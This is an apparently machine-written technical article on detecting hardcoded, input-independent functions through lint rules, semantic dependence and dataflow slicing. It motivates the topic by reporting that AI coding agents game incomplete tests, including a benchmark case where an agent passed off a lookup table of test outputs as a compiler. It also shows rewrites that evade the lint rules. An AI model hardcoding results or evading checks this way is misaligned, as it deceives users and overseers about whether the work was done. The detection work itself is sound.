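# Static and dataflow analysis for functions whose outputs ignore their inputs

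## What does it mean for a function to ignore its inputs?

A function is a named piece of code that takes values, called parameters, and returns a result. The result should usually vary with the parameters. For example, a function that calculates income tax should return more for a larger income. A function ignores its inputs, or is input-independent, when it returns the same result for every value of its parameters. This is sometimes correct, as when a function returns the price for a carrier that charges one flat rate. In other cases, the function contains a hardcoded substitution, which is code that returns a value fixed in advance when the task asked the programmer to compute it.

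One way to find such code is static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. It ranges from lint rules, which match suspicious patterns in source code, to dataflow analysis, which works out how values can move from one statement to another. The alternative is to run the function on different inputs and compare the results. Compilers have relied on static analysis since the early 1960s. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) lists several questions for compilers, including whether a variable depends on the program's input. If it does not, the compiler can compute the value once, ahead of time, which makes the program faster. But a constant result is a bug in a function whose job is to calculate something.

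The way developers train AI coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code with little supervision, gives these agents a particular reason to produce this bug. Their training rewards come from automated tests, and when the tests are incomplete, an agent can earn full credit without solving the task, as Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. Finished agents also work towards whatever check they can run. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) allowed two commercial agents to use a suite of 222 tests while rebuilding a software library. Seven of twelve runs ended with a near-perfect score but with at least one audited part of the library missing or never called.

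### A shipping quote and nine faulty versions

Suppose the task is a function that prices a delivery at a base fee of 4.00, plus 0.50 per kilogram, plus 0.02 per kilometre. A correct version takes one line:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, distance_km):
    return 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 0.02 * distance_km
```

A 5 kg parcel going 300 km costs 4.00 + 2.50 + 6.00 = 12.50. A 10 kg parcel going 100 km costs 4.00 + 5.00 + 2.00 = 11.00. The tests use these two parcels, (5, 300) and (10, 100), as inputs. Each of the nine fragments below can replace the function body, and all nine pass the test on (5, 300).

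```python
# Variant 1: a bare constant
return 12.50

# Variant 2: a branch whose arms are identical
if weight_kg > 20:
    return 12.50
else:
    return 12.50

# Variant 3: the real fee, logged and then dropped
fee = 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 0.02 * distance_km
logging.info("fee: %.2f", fee)
return 12.50
```

Variant 3 is the most likely to get past a hurried reviewer. It contains the correct formula and logs the correct fees, but never returns them to the caller.

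```python
# Variant 4: the constant goes through a list
quotes = [12.50]
return quotes[0]

# Variant 5: a helper that ignores its arguments
def look_up_rate(weight, distance):
    return 12.50
return look_up_rate(weight_kg, distance_km)

# Variant 6: the weight cancels out
y = weight_kg
y = y - weight_kg
return 12.50 + y
```

Here the number no longer stands alone after the word `return`, so a reader has to do some work to see that nothing else can come out. In variant 6 the work is arithmetic: `y` is zero for every finite weight. (Python's floating-point infinity is an exception, since subtracting it from itself gives "not a number". No parcel weighs that much.)

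```python
# Variant 7: a table of the tested inputs
quotes = {(5, 300): 12.50, (10, 100): 11.00}
return quotes.get((weight_kg, distance_km), 10.00)

# Variant 8: the distance term frozen at its test value
return 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 6.00

# Variant 9: a real service with a made-up fallback
try:
    return rate_service.quote(weight_kg, distance_km)
except Exception:
    return 12.50
```

None of the last three variants is constant. Variant 8 is correct for every weight when the parcel travels 300 km. Variant 9 is correct until the pricing service fails, after which it gives every customer the price of one test parcel.

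Variant 7, an input-keyed lookup, recognises particular inputs and returns stored answers for them. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, documents a case in which an agent was asked to write a C compiler. The agent ran the public test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it delivered computes a short fingerprint of its input, looks it up in the table and emits code that prints the stored answer. It passed 97% of the tests that the agent could see and none of the held-out tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists code that branches on sample inputs or expected strings as a form of overfitting to visible tests. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, rates confirmed special-casing of inputs as high in severity when it affects required behaviour.

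What counts as hardcoding is partly a matter of convention. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) uses the word only for code whose answers come from the test cases, which includes both the lookup table and the constant 12.50. It excludes placeholders that return a fixed guess unrelated to the tests, and algorithms that treat small inputs separately for good reason. Under that definition, a function that always returned 0.00 would be unfinished rather than hardcoded. It would still be a hardcoded substitution in the wider sense, because the task was to calculate a number and the function returns a stored one.

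### Semantic and syntactic dependence

To say precisely what variants 1 to 6 have in common takes a definition of "depends on". Cousot (2019), in *Abstract Semantic Dependency*, gives one for pure functions, which always return the same result for the same arguments and have no other effects: the function depends on a parameter if and only if changing only that parameter changes the result. For a quote $f$ with weight $w$ and distance $d$, this becomes

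$$f \text{ depends on } w \iff \exists\, w_1, w_2, d:\; f(w_1, d) \neq f(w_2, d).$$

In words, there are two weights that give different quotes at the same distance. In the correct function, for example, 5 kg and 6 kg at 300 km give quotes of 12.50 and 13.00. In variants 1 to 6, changing only the weight or only the distance never changes the quote. This condition is called semantic dependence because it concerns what the program does rather than how it is written. Mastroeni and Zanardini applied the same condition to single expressions in *Data Dependencies and Program Slicing* (2008), where an expression depends on a variable if changing only that variable's value can change the expression's result.

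A function that depends on none of its parameters in this sense is input-independent. This needs a short argument because the definition changes only one parameter at a time. To get from $(w, d)$ to any other input $(w', d')$, we can change the weight first and then the distance. Neither step alters the result, so $f(w, d) = f(w', d) = f(w', d')$.

Most tools use syntactic dependence, which is easier to compute. It holds when a chain of assignments, calls and branches in the program text leads from the parameter to the result. For a single expression, the usual rule is that it depends on every variable written in it. Cousot calls this rule "very coarse" because an expression's value can depend on far fewer variables than appear in it. For example, the value of `x - x` doesn't depend on `x`. Mastroeni and Zanardini give the example `z + y - y`, whose value depends only on `z`.

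The nine variants sort themselves by the two notions as follows.

| Variant | Result really depends on | Text leads to the result from | Quote for (10, 100); correct is 11.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bare constant | neither | neither | 12.50 |
| 2, identical arms | neither | weight | 12.50 |
| 3, fee logged and dropped | neither | neither | 12.50 |
| 4, one-element list | neither | neither | 12.50 |
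| 5, idle helper | neither | both, unless the tracing enters the helper | 12.50 |
| 6, weight cancels | neither | weight | 12.50 |
| 7, table of tested inputs | both | both | 11.00 |
| 8, frozen distance | weight | weight | 15.00 |
| 9, service with fallback | both, while the service works | both | 11.00, or 12.50 in an outage |

If the tracing covers every assignment, call and branch, a real dependence always leaves a chain in the text, but a chain can also exist without a real dependence. The false dependence created by the branch in variant 2 is hard to remove. Mastroeni and Zanardini discuss an `if` statement whose arms both set `w` to 0, and they concede that a semantic reading of each expression on its own cannot remove the false dependence. The condition does vary with the input, but it is irrelevant because both arms produce the same value, which only an analysis of the whole statement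 can detect.

Two of the variants are not pure functions, so the definition needs care. In variant 3, the log entry depends on both parameters, while the returned quote depends on neither. Cousot handles this by defining dependence for one variable at one point in the program, and for a quote the relevant point is the return. Variant 9 has a hidden third input, the state of the pricing service. The weight affects the quote only when the service is up; otherwise the function is constant, like variant 1. Under the formula, the function as a whole depends on the weight because one differing pair is enough, but this result does not rule out a constant quote during an outage.

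Semantic dependence is a weak requirement, as the lookup table (variant 7) shows. Changing the weight from 5 to 6 at 300 km changes its quote from 12.50 to 10.00, so it depends on the weight, and a similar change shows that it depends on the distance. It is still wrong for almost every parcel. The last column of the table shows that the second test catches variants 1 to 6 and the frozen distance, but the lookup table passes it. If a third visible test were added, the writer of the lookup table could pass it by adding one more entry.

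### Why the definition compares two runs

Whether a function's output depends on an input is a property of a set of runs. A single run that takes (5, 300) and returns 12.50 fits both the correct function and a function that always returns 12.50. Other requirements can fail in a single run. For example, if a quote must never be negative, one negative quote is a violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls properties of sets of runs "hyperproperties". Its main examples come from security, where a system keeps a secret if changing the secret changes nothing that an outsider can see. This is the same condition as ignoring an input, except that in security it is the goal.

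Independence is what Clarkson and Schneider call a 2-safety property, meaning that any violation can be shown with at most two runs. One pair of runs can therefore prove dependence. The quotes for (5, 300) and (6, 300) differ, so the function uses the weight, and no later run can change that. The two runs should differ in only one parameter. If the quotes for (5, 300) and (10, 100) differ, the function uses at least one of the parameters, but the comparison doesn't show which.

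A pair with equal results proves very little. The correct function charges 12.50 for (5, 300) and also for (9, 200), because 4.00 + 4.50 + 4.00 comes to the same amount. The lookup table returns 10.00 for (6, 300) and (7, 300) although it does use the weight. Independence is a claim about all pairs:

$$\forall\, w_1, w_2, d:\; f(w_1, d) = f(w_2, d).$$

If the set of possible inputs is small enough, one can test them all. Whole kilograms up to 30 and whole kilometres up to 1,000 give 30,000 possible parcels, so 30,000 runs would show whether a pure function ignores an input. But Python stores an ordinary decimal number in 64 bits, so two such parameters allow up to $2^{128}$ combinations, which is too many to run. Establishing that the function ignores an input then requires reasoning from its code.

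Møller and Schwartzbach repeat Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. For hardcoded constants the remark needs turning round. What a pair of runs can reveal is a dependence, and here the dependence is what should be there; its absence is the bug. Comparing runs can therefore clear a function of being constant, but can convict it only by trying every input. (A test with a known correct answer can convict at once, as the second shipping test does, but somebody has to know the answer.)

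### Misses, false alarms and over-approximation

Reasoning from the code is also limited, because no analyser can decide semantic dependence correctly for every function. Møller and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a variable that holds 17 unless a simulated computation halts. Similarly, a version of `shipping_quote` could simulate another program for `weight_kg` steps and return 13.50 if that program has finished by then and 12.50 if it has not. If the simulated program ever finishes, a heavy enough parcel changes the quote; if it runs forever, the quote is constant. An analyser that could always tell whether a function is constant could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved in 1937 that no general method can do that.

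Tools approximate instead, and they can go wrong in two directions. A miss is a hardcoded substitution that a tool leaves unreported. A false alarm is a report on a function that does use its inputs. Which of them a tool is prone to follows from how it approximates, and Cousot's terms make this easy to see. Potential dependence contains every real dependence and possibly some that are not real, so it is an over-approximation. Definite dependence contains only real ones and may leave some out:

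$$\text{definite} \subseteq \text{exact} \subseteq \text{potential}.$$

In variant 6, the weight cancels. An analysis that computes potential dependence by following the program text finds a chain from the weight to the result but none from the distance. The potential set contains every real dependence, so a parameter missing from it is certainly unused, and the report "distance unused" is correct. Urban and Müller, in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, build their analysis on this guarantee. A parameter in the set, such as the weight, may or may not affect the result. If the distance parameter were deleted from variant 6, the same analysis would report nothing, even though the function returns 12.50 for every parcel. It would also report nothing for variant 5, without any deletion, if it assumed that a helper uses whatever it receives.

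An over-approximation of dependence therefore causes no false alarms when used to find ignored inputs, but it can miss some of them. It can even miss all of them. Cousot notes that a table in which every variable depends on every other is a correct over-approximation, yet a tool built on that table would report nothing. The hard part is shrinking the set of potential dependences without dropping a real one. Cousot does this by combining the dependence analysis with one that tracks values, which is enough to detect when a variable cancels out.

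Much of the literature on these analyses comes from security, where a tool looks for dependences, such as that of a public message on a password. The tool may report dependences that don't exist, which causes false alarms, but it misses no real leak. This guarantee reverses when the tool is used to find hardcoded constants, because the fault is now a missing dependence. A dependence reported in error can hide a real fault, but any fault the tool does report is genuine. Møller and Schwartzbach warn that "sound", the usual term for such a guarantee, changes meaning with the application in this way. A verification tool is sound if it misses no errors of its kind, while an automated testing tool is sound if every error it reports is genuine.

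Comparing pairs of runs produces the set at the other end of the chain. Each pair whose outputs differ establishes one definite dependence, and a tool could report every function for which it has found none. It would catch all six constant variants, but it would also wrongly report a legitimate surcharge that applies only above 30 kg if it tried only weights of 5, 10 and 20 kg.

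## What do lint rules for constant returns, unused parameters and hardcoded literals catch?

A linter scans source code for suspicious patterns, often every time a developer saves a file. Many linters have rules against functions that return a constant, unused parameters and unexplained numbers. Developers wrote these rules to keep code readable rather than to catch made-up results, as the rules' exemptions and recommended fixes show. Combined with a simple comparison against the test file, the rules still report all nine faulty shipping quotes, but a one-line rewrite can evade nearly all of these checks.

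### How a rule matches a syntax tree

Before it applies any rule, a linter parses the source code into a syntax tree. Each node of the tree stands for one piece of the program, such as a function, a `return`, a sum or a number. These are the trees for the `return` statement of variant 1 (left) and of the correct function (right):

```text
Return                     Return
└─ Constant 12.5           └─ Add
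                              ├─ Add
                              │  ├─ Constant 4.0
                              │  └─ Multiply
                              │     ├─ Constant 0.5
                              │     └─ Name weight_kg
                              └─ Multiply
                                 ├─ Constant 0.02
                                 └─ Name distance_km
```

A rule names a kind of node to visit and a condition to test there. The following example uses Python's standard `ast` module to report functions whose only statement returns a constant:

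```python
import ast

class ConstantReturn(ast.NodeVisitor):
    def visit_FunctionDef(self, node):
        if (len(node.body) == 1
                and isinstance(node.body[0], ast.Return)
                and isinstance(node.body[0].value, ast.Constant)):
            print(node.name, "only returns a constant")
        self.generic_visit(node)
```

Variant 1 meets all three conditions. The correct function fails the last one because the node under its `return` is an addition. Variant 4, the one-element list, fails the first condition because it has two statements. The rule would still miss it if it were shortened to `return [12.50][0]`, because the node under the `return` would be an index lookup. The rule never checks whether the function has parameters. Trivial differences can also make it miss a constant return. A docstring counts as a second statement, so the rule misses variant 1 if it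 has one. The rule also misses `return -1`, because Python parses `-1` as a minus sign applied to the constant 1.

Published rules have the same structure. In Pylint's source code, the rule on unexplained numbers in this widely used Python linter examines only comparisons, such as `weight_kg > 20`. If exactly one side is a constant, the rule reports that constant unless it is on a short list of allowed values. The rule never examines `return` statements, so no setting can make it report `return 12.50`.

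Some rules try to work out values as well as match the syntax tree. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) describes a check from Android Lint, the standard linter for Android apps, that finds random-number generators with a fixed seed. The check visits every call to a method named `setSeed` and confirms that the method belongs to the class `SecureRandom`. It then passes the argument to a helper that tries to work out its value without running the program, and reports the call if the helper succeeds. A rule about constant returns could do the same with the returned expression, but the best-known one does not.

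### Constant returns

That rule is S3400, a Java rule in SonarSource's analyser SonarQube. According to SonarSource's *Java static code analysis*, it reports methods whose only statement returns a constant value. Such a method adds a needless call and misleads developers into thinking that "something more is done". SonarSource recommends declaring a named constant instead. This would be poor advice for a fake shipping quote, since every customer would still pay 12.50 after the value was moved to a constant called `SHIPPING_QUOTE`.

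S3400 ignores three types of method: those that override another method, those that carry an annotation, and those that a subclass could override because neither the method nor its class rules this out. A private, static or final method is eligible, as is any method in a final class or a record (a compact Java class for holding data). These exemptions cover the places where a stub is most likely to sit. Suppose the shipping company's code defines an interface, which is a list of methods that every carrier must provide:

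```java
interface Carrier {
    double quote(double weightKg, double distanceKm);
}

class ParcelCarrier implements Carrier {
    @Override
    public double quote(double weightKg, double distanceKm) {
        return 12.50;
    }
}
```

The stub meets all three exemptions, and any one would be enough. S3400 also skips a web endpoint that returns made-up data if it has the `@RequestMapping` annotation, which the Spring framework uses to connect a method to a web address. But S3400 would report the same line in a static helper method.

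The exemptions are reasonable because a flat-rate carrier also has to implement `quote`, and the linter cannot distinguish its constant return from a stub's. JetBrains' *Method always returns the same value* (2026), which documents a similar inspection in the Java editor IntelliJ IDEA, explains that a contract may require an overriding method to return a specific constant, and that subclasses may return different values.

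Even where S3400 applies, it is easy to silence. In 2026 MarkLee131, in *False negative java:S3400*, reported this pair of methods on Sonar's user forum:

```java
static String label() {
    return "fixed";                                             // reported
}
static String label() {
    return java.util.Collections.singletonList("fixed").get(0); // not reported
}
```

The second method puts the string into a one-element list and takes it out again, which is variant 4 in a single statement. A Sonar employee confirmed that S3400, "Methods should not return constants", matches only a literal written directly in the code and does not evaluate indirect expressions, even when they always produce the same value. MarkLee131 had doubted that extending the rule was practical and suggested narrowing its description instead. The employee agreed that the wording can suggest a broader scope than the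 implementation has, and referred both the wording and the scope to the developers.

Sonar's rule S3516 covers methods with several `return` statements that all return the same value. SonarSource illustrates it with a method built like this one:

```java
static double quote(double weightKg) {
    double price = 12.50;
    if (weightKg > 20) {
        return price;
    }
    return price;  // reported
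}
```

S3400 misses this method because it has more than one statement. S3516 uses symbolic execution, which follows the paths through a method with placeholders for its inputs. Here the engine gives `weightKg` an unknown value and records that `price` is 12.50. At the `if` it follows two paths, one where the parcel weighs more than 20 kg and one where it does not. Since `price` is still 12.50 at the end of both, the rule reports the method. SonarSource considers a single invariant return poor design at worst, but calls returning the same value on all paths "surely a bug".

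Variant 2, with its two identical arms, fits this description. S3516 requires several returns, so the function would not fit if each arm assigned 12.50 to a variable and a single `return` followed, or if it were written in one line as `return 12.50 if weight_kg > 20 else 12.50`. JetBrains' *Conditional expression with identical branches* describes a separate inspection for the Java equivalent of that line, with the example `x == 10 ? 4 : 4`.

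Because S3516 follows paths, it can catch more than S3400, but it can also raise false alarms. In *Possible FP*, posted in November 2017, René showed a method that S3516 had reported as invariant although it could return both true and false. The method looped over a list, set one of three flags whenever an entry matched, and returned true if all three flags were set. S3516 reported the method only when the loop also checked that two fields of the entry were filled in. Michael Gumowski, a developer at SonarSource, replied in January 2018 that this looked like an obvious false alarm, most probably caused by the way the engine handled loops. He could not reproduce it with a newer version, and René found that the latest version no longer produced it.

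Neither of them established the cause. The engine may have followed the loop too few times. Each entry can set only one flag, so the method needs at least three passes through the loop to return true. An engine that stopped after two would see only paths that return false, though this would not explain why the extra check mattered. An engine that drops a real path no longer over-approximates dependence, so its reports of independence can be wrong.

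Other tools divide the ground differently:

- detekt, an analyser for the language Kotlin, has a rule called `FunctionOnlyReturningConstant`. detekt enables it by default. By default it also leaves out overridable functions and what Kotlin calls actual functions, which supply the platform-specific version of a shared declaration. A project can exempt further functions by name.
- IntelliJ's inspection for repeated return values works in two modes. In the editor, it reports only methods that have more than one return, override nothing and cannot be overridden, which makes it close to S3516. When a developer runs it over a whole project, JetBrains drops these limits, and it reports any method that always returns the same constant, as well as families of overriding methods that all return the same one.
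- A second IntelliJ inspection covers families in which each class returns its own constant. Three carriers with three different made-up prices would match. As JetBrains' *Method returns per-class constant* (2026) notes, it runs only on request and never in the editor.
- For C#, DevExpress' *CRR0013* describes an analyser that reports a method returning false both inside and after an `if`. Developers switch it on with a checkbox.

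IntelliJ's whole-project mode is therefore the best of these at finding a stub behind an interface. It may also catch variant 3, which logs the real fee and then returns 12.50, because its description does not restrict it to single-statement methods. However, someone has to remember to run it.

### Unused parameters and variables

Rules about unused parameters disregard what a function returns and check whether its body reads each parameter at all. This is enough to expose variant 4. The list hides the constant from S3400, but the function still has no use for `weight_kg` or `distance_km`, so the rule in Pylint's *unused-argument / W0613* reports both. (It could do nothing with the `label` method above, which has no parameters.)

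Most major languages have a rule for unused parameters. The Python linter Ruff has ARG001. The compiler GCC has the option `-Wunused-parameter`, which `-Wall` alone does not turn on. The LLVM project's linter, clang-tidy, also has a check for C++. For JavaScript, ESLint includes `no-unused-vars` in its recommended configuration, and one of the rule's examples of incorrect code is a function that takes `foo` and returns 5.

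ESLint's default setting has a gap that matters for partly hardcoded functions. It skips any unused parameter that comes before the last one in use. Of these two functions, it reports only the first:

```javascript
// Distance frozen at its test value: reported
function quoteA(weightKg, distanceKm) {
    return 4.00 + 0.50 * weightKg + 6.00;
}

// Weight frozen at its test value: not reported
function quoteB(weightKg, distanceKm) {
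    return 4.00 + 2.50 + 0.02 * distanceKm;
}
```

The default makes sense for ordinary JavaScript. Callers pass arguments by position, so nobody can delete an unused first parameter without shifting the second. But it is the wrong choice for finding hardcoded substitutions, because whether the linter reports a parameter that a constant has replaced depends on the order of the parameters. Setting the `args` option to `all` removes this dependence.

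All these tools need some way to mark a parameter as unused on purpose, and in Python the usual way is an underscore at the start of the name. Astral's *unused-function-argument (ARG001)* recommends it. By default, Pylint's *Standard Checkers* exempt names that begin with an underscore, `ignored_` or `unused_`. The following version of variant 1 therefore produces no warning from W0613:

```python
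def shipping_quote(_weight_kg, _distance_km):
    return 12.50
```

The new names would break any caller that passes `weight_kg=5` by name, but calls by position would still work. In ESLint the underscore has no effect unless a project configures a pattern for it. C++ programmers can leave the parameter unnamed, and clang-tidy can make this change automatically. LLVM's *unused parameters* shows the fix turning `int i` into `int /*i*/`, or removing the parameter altogether when the function is private to its file. Either fix removes the warning, but the result is still hardcoded. If a change adds an underscore to a parameter that the task requires the function to use, a reviewer has reason to question it.

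Methods that implement an interface cause the same problem here as they do for S3400, since a flat-rate carrier has to accept a weight and a distance whether or not it needs them. By default, clang-tidy checks such methods, which C++ calls virtual, so it would report a C++ version of the `ParcelCarrier` stub. In April 2023 PiotrZSL, in *[clang-tidy] Added IgnoreVirtual option to misc-unused-parameters*, added an option to skip them so that users could quickly remove many potential false alarms. clang-tidy also ignores functions with an empty body because, according to LLVM, there is "basically no place for a bug to hide" in them. Ruff's rule for class methods is more lenient and exempts those marked with `@typing.override`, according to Astral's *unused-class-method-argument (ARG003)*. Removing a parameter from one of these could make a type checker report that the subclass can no longer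 be used in place of its parent.

When a rule of this type reports a parameter, the report is nearly always correct, because the rule over-approximates dependence. Exceptions come from unusual features such as Python's `locals()`, which gives access to every local variable without naming any of them. A correct report does not necessarily indicate a fault, since some carriers do charge by weight alone.

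The rules miss far more than they wrongly report, because they count any read as a use. Variant 6 reads the weight twice but cancels it out. Variant 3 reads both parameters to compute a fee that it never returns. A rule on unused variables could still report `fee` if the function only assigned it, but variant 3 also logs it, and ESLint and similar tools treat passing a value to a function as a use. Even without a log, a programmer could avoid the warning by adding `_ = (weight_kg, distance_km)`, which reads both parameters and does nothing with them.

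### Hardcoded literals

Many linters discourage magic numbers, which are unexplained numbers in code. Their rules differ in where they apply and which numbers they allow. detekt's rule covers most code but by default skips numbers in declarations of constants and local variables. Pylint's rule checks only comparisons and, according to *magic-value-comparison / R2004*, runs only after a project loads an optional plugin. Ruff has adopted the same rule, which Astral describes in *magic-value-comparison (PLR2004)*. The clang-tidy page on *magic numbers* lists that tool's defaults, and thai-lint's *magic numbers linter* permits an unusually long list of values.

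| Tool | Where the rule applies | Numbers allowed by default |
|---|---|---|
| detekt | most code outside declarations | −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Pylint | comparisons only | −1, 0, 1 |
| Ruff | comparisons only | common values such as 0 and 1 |
| clang-tidy | expressions in general, including returned values | 0 always; whole numbers 1 to 4 |
| thai-lint | code in general | −1 to 5, 10, 100, 1,000 |

Rules limited to comparisons are of little use for finding hardcoded results. In variant 2, Pylint's plugin would report the 20 in `weight_kg > 20` but miss both copies of 12.50. A broader rule would find the 12.50, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary code. A rule that allowed only 0 and 1 would give three warnings for the correct shipping function (for 4.00, 0.50 and 0.02) and one for the hardcoded variant 1. LLVM's *readability magic numbers* illustrates clang-tidy's rule with equally ordinary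 code: a tax rate in a price, pi in the area of a circle, and an error code that a function returns. In each case the remedy is to name the number, and naming 12.50 would satisfy the rule too.

The lists of allowed values also cause misses. They contain the numbers programmers use most, which are often the ones a fake returns, such as 0 for "no errors", 1 for "one match found" or 100 for a perfect percentage score.

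A more useful check compares the literals in a change with the expected values in the tests. The tool parses the test file, collects the numbers or strings on the expected side of each assertion, does the same for the lines that the change adds to the program, and reports any value that appears in both. For the shipping quote, the tests contain:

```python
assert shipping_quote(5, 300) == 12.50
assert shipping_quote(10, 100) == 11.00
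```

The correct function contains neither expected value, while variants 1 to 7 and variant 9 all contain 12.50. The lookup table in variant 7 is the clearest case because it contains both expected values next to their inputs. The comparison is therefore an easy way to find candidates for the special-casing that TestJack rates as high in severity. It misses variant 8, whose literals are 4.00, 0.50 and 6.00. The 6.00 is the hardcoded distance charge for 300 km, an intermediate result that does not appear in any test.

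Matches can also arise by chance. Suppose the company introduces a surcharge of 11.00 for parcels over 30 kg:

```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, distance_km):
    fee = 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 0.02 * distance_km
    if weight_kg > 30:
        fee += 11.00
    return fee
```

This function is correct and passes both tests. But 11.00 happens to be the right price for 10 kg and 100 km, so the tool reports it. How often this happens depends on the size of the test suite. Assume that prices run in steps of 0.50 up to 50.00, which gives 100 possible values, and that a change introduces three of them at random. With two expected values in the tests, the probability of at least one accidental match is

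$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 6\%.$$

With forty expected values, the probability rises to $1 - 0.60^3$, or about 78%. Some matches are not accidental. A sensible tester might check that a parcel with zero weight and zero distance costs 4.00, which is the base fee in the correct function.

A stricter tool could report an expected value only when it appears together with its own inputs, as in the lookup table. This would remove nearly all the chance matches, but it would also miss every constant variant, because those contain 12.50 without the 5 or the 300. The looser version is probably better for a reviewer with a handful of changes to read, who can dismiss a chance match like the surcharge at a glance.

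The comparison also depends on how both sides write their numbers. If the function returns `25 / 2`, the value 12.50 never appears in its text. A tool can handle this by evaluating simple expressions before it compares them. JetBrains' *Constant expression can be evaluated* (2024) describes an inspection that evaluates such expressions, replacing `2 + 2` with 4 and `Math.sqrt(9.0)` with 3.0. If the calculation is spread over several statements, the tool needs constant propagation, a form of dataflow analysis. Tests that calculate their expected values or load them from a data file have no literals to match in their source code.

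### How much does an equivalent rewrite change?

The one-element list and the `25 / 2` are examples of a general weakness in rules that match a program's form. Rewriting the code can change a rule's result even when the program's behaviour stays the same. *STAAGENT* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in five widely used Java analysers: SpotBugs, SonarQube, ErrorProne, Infer and PMD.

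The researchers selected 700 rules on correctness, security and performance. For each rule, a language model read the description and wrote a short program containing the fault, along with tests to confirm that the fault was there. It then rewrote the program in up to nine ways that should leave its behaviour unchanged, with three versions of each. Some rewrites renamed a variable or duplicated an assignment. Others inserted a branch or loop that could never run, and one added a number and subtracted it again, much as variant 6 does with the weight. The researchers then ran the analyser on the original and on every rewrite that passed the same tests.

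In one case, the faulty program took the absolute value of a hash code, an integer that Java computes from an object. This fails for the smallest integer, which has no positive counterpart, so the result stays negative. SpotBugs flagged the original program, but no longer did after the model inserted a `switch` statement that did not affect the program's behavior.

Nnorom and colleagues found 64 faults in how the five tools' rules worked. In 43 of them, the analyser flagged the original program but missed at least one rewrite; in the other 21, it missed the original as well. SonarQube accounted for 18 of the 64. Rewrites that added branches or loops exposed more of these inconsistencies than renaming did. The language models also flagged many false inconsistencies, so two of the researchers checked every flagged case by hand. Only 3 of the 25 inconsistencies that DeepSeek flagged in SonarQube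 were real. By publication, the analysers' developers had fixed two of the 64 faults and confirmed three more.

The experiment left out style and maintainability rules, including S3400 and S3516, so it gives no failure rate for constant-return rules. There is little reason to expect a lower one, since the excluded rules work on the same kinds of program representation and the `singletonList` case is an example of the inconsistency the experiment looked for. Nobody chose the experiment's rewrites to defeat a particular rule. A programmer or coding agent that can run the linter and keep revising until the warnings stop is much more likely to find a rewrite that does.

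A team could respond by writing stricter rules itself or having a language model write them. Fakorede and colleagues tested four models on 113 real Android Lint checks. The models saw only a description of each rule, not the text of its tests, so they could not hardcode the test cases. Given error messages and retrieved documentation, the best model produced a working check within five attempts 85% of the time. Of the generated checks that compiled but failed their tests, 87% missed an issue they should have reported. This defect is easy to overlook because the check's output is the same for a faulty program as for a clean one. Running a new rule on a few known fakes before adding it can reveal the problem.

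For the shipping quote, a single line is enough to get past most of the rules in this section:

```python
return 25 / 2 + 0 * weight_kg * distance_km
```

The function quotes 12.50 for every parcel. S3400 and similar rules don't flag it because it returns a sum rather than a constant. Unused-parameter rules don't flag it because it reads both parameters, and comparing its literals with the tests' expected values finds no match for 25, 2 or 0. Only a broad magic-number rule would report it, for the 25, and that rule would also report the 0.50 in the correct function.

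### The nine variants against the three families

The table below applies each rule, as documented, to static methods that qualify for no exemption. For literals, it uses the comparison with expected test values because a broad magic-number rule would report the correct function as well as all nine variants.

| Variant | Constant-return rules | Unused-parameter rules | Literals matched against tests |
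|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bare constant | reported (S3400) | both parameters | 12.50 |
| 2, identical arms | reported (S3516) | distance | 12.50 |
| 3, fee logged and dropped | missed by Sonar's rules; IntelliJ's whole-project mode may report it | missed | 12.50 |
| 4, one-element list | missed | both parameters | 12.50 |
| 5, idle helper | reported, in the helper (S3400) | both parameters, in the helper | 12.50 |
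| 6, weight cancels | missed | distance | 12.50 |
| 7, table of tested inputs | missed | missed | 12.50 and 11.00 |
| 8, frozen distance | missed | distance | missed |
| 9, service with fallback | missed | missed | 12.50 |

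## How does dataflow analysis show that a return value does not depend on a parameter?

Variant 3 passes the lint rules on unused parameters because it reads both parameters to compute a fee. To find the fault, a tool has to trace the fee and establish that it goes only to the log. Dataflow analysis does this by working out which earlier statements could have supplied each value that a statement reads. If no chain of assignments and branches leads from a parameter to the `return`, the parameter cannot affect the result.

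### The backward slice

The analysis first builds a control-flow graph, whose arrows lead from each statement to those that can run immediately after it. Here is the graph for the correct shipping function with a surcharge on heavy parcels:

```text
1  def shipping_quote(weight_kg, distance_km):
2      fee = 4.00 + 0.50 * weight_kg + 0.02 * distance_km
3      if weight_kg > 30:
4          fee = fee + 11.00
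5      return fee

1 → 2 → 3 ── yes ──→ 4 → 5
        └─── no ───────→ 5
```

The graph determines two kinds of dependence. A statement is data-dependent on an earlier one if it reads a variable that the earlier one assigns, and some path between them doesn't reassign that variable. Line 5 is data-dependent on line 4 and, because light parcels skip the surcharge, also on line 2. A statement is control-dependent on a branch if one way out of the branch always leads to the statement while the other can bypass it. Line 4 is control-dependent on line 3, but line 5 is not, since it runs whichever way the branch goes.

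To compute a backward slice, a tool starts from the `return`, adds every statement the `return` depends on in either sense, and repeats this for each new statement until it finds no more. In this example, the slice contains all five lines. The tool treats each parameter as a separate assignment on line 1, so it can also list which parameters are in the slice.

Programmers sliced programs mentally before tools did. Weiser's *Program Slicing* describes slicing as a method that experienced programmers use to reduce a program to the part that produces some chosen behaviour. It shows that finding such slices is unsolvable in general and gives a dataflow algorithm that approximates them. Tip's *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (1994) includes in a slice whatever might influence the values at the chosen point, so a slice is an over-approximation. In 1987, Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren combined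 data and control dependence in a single program dependence graph, which lets a tool compute a slice just by following arrows backwards.

For variant 3, the reads and assignments are:

| Line | Assigns | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1, function header | `weight_kg`, `distance_km` | nothing |
| 2, `fee = 4.00 + …` | `fee` | `weight_kg`, `distance_km` |
| 3, `logging.info(…, fee)` | nothing | `fee` |
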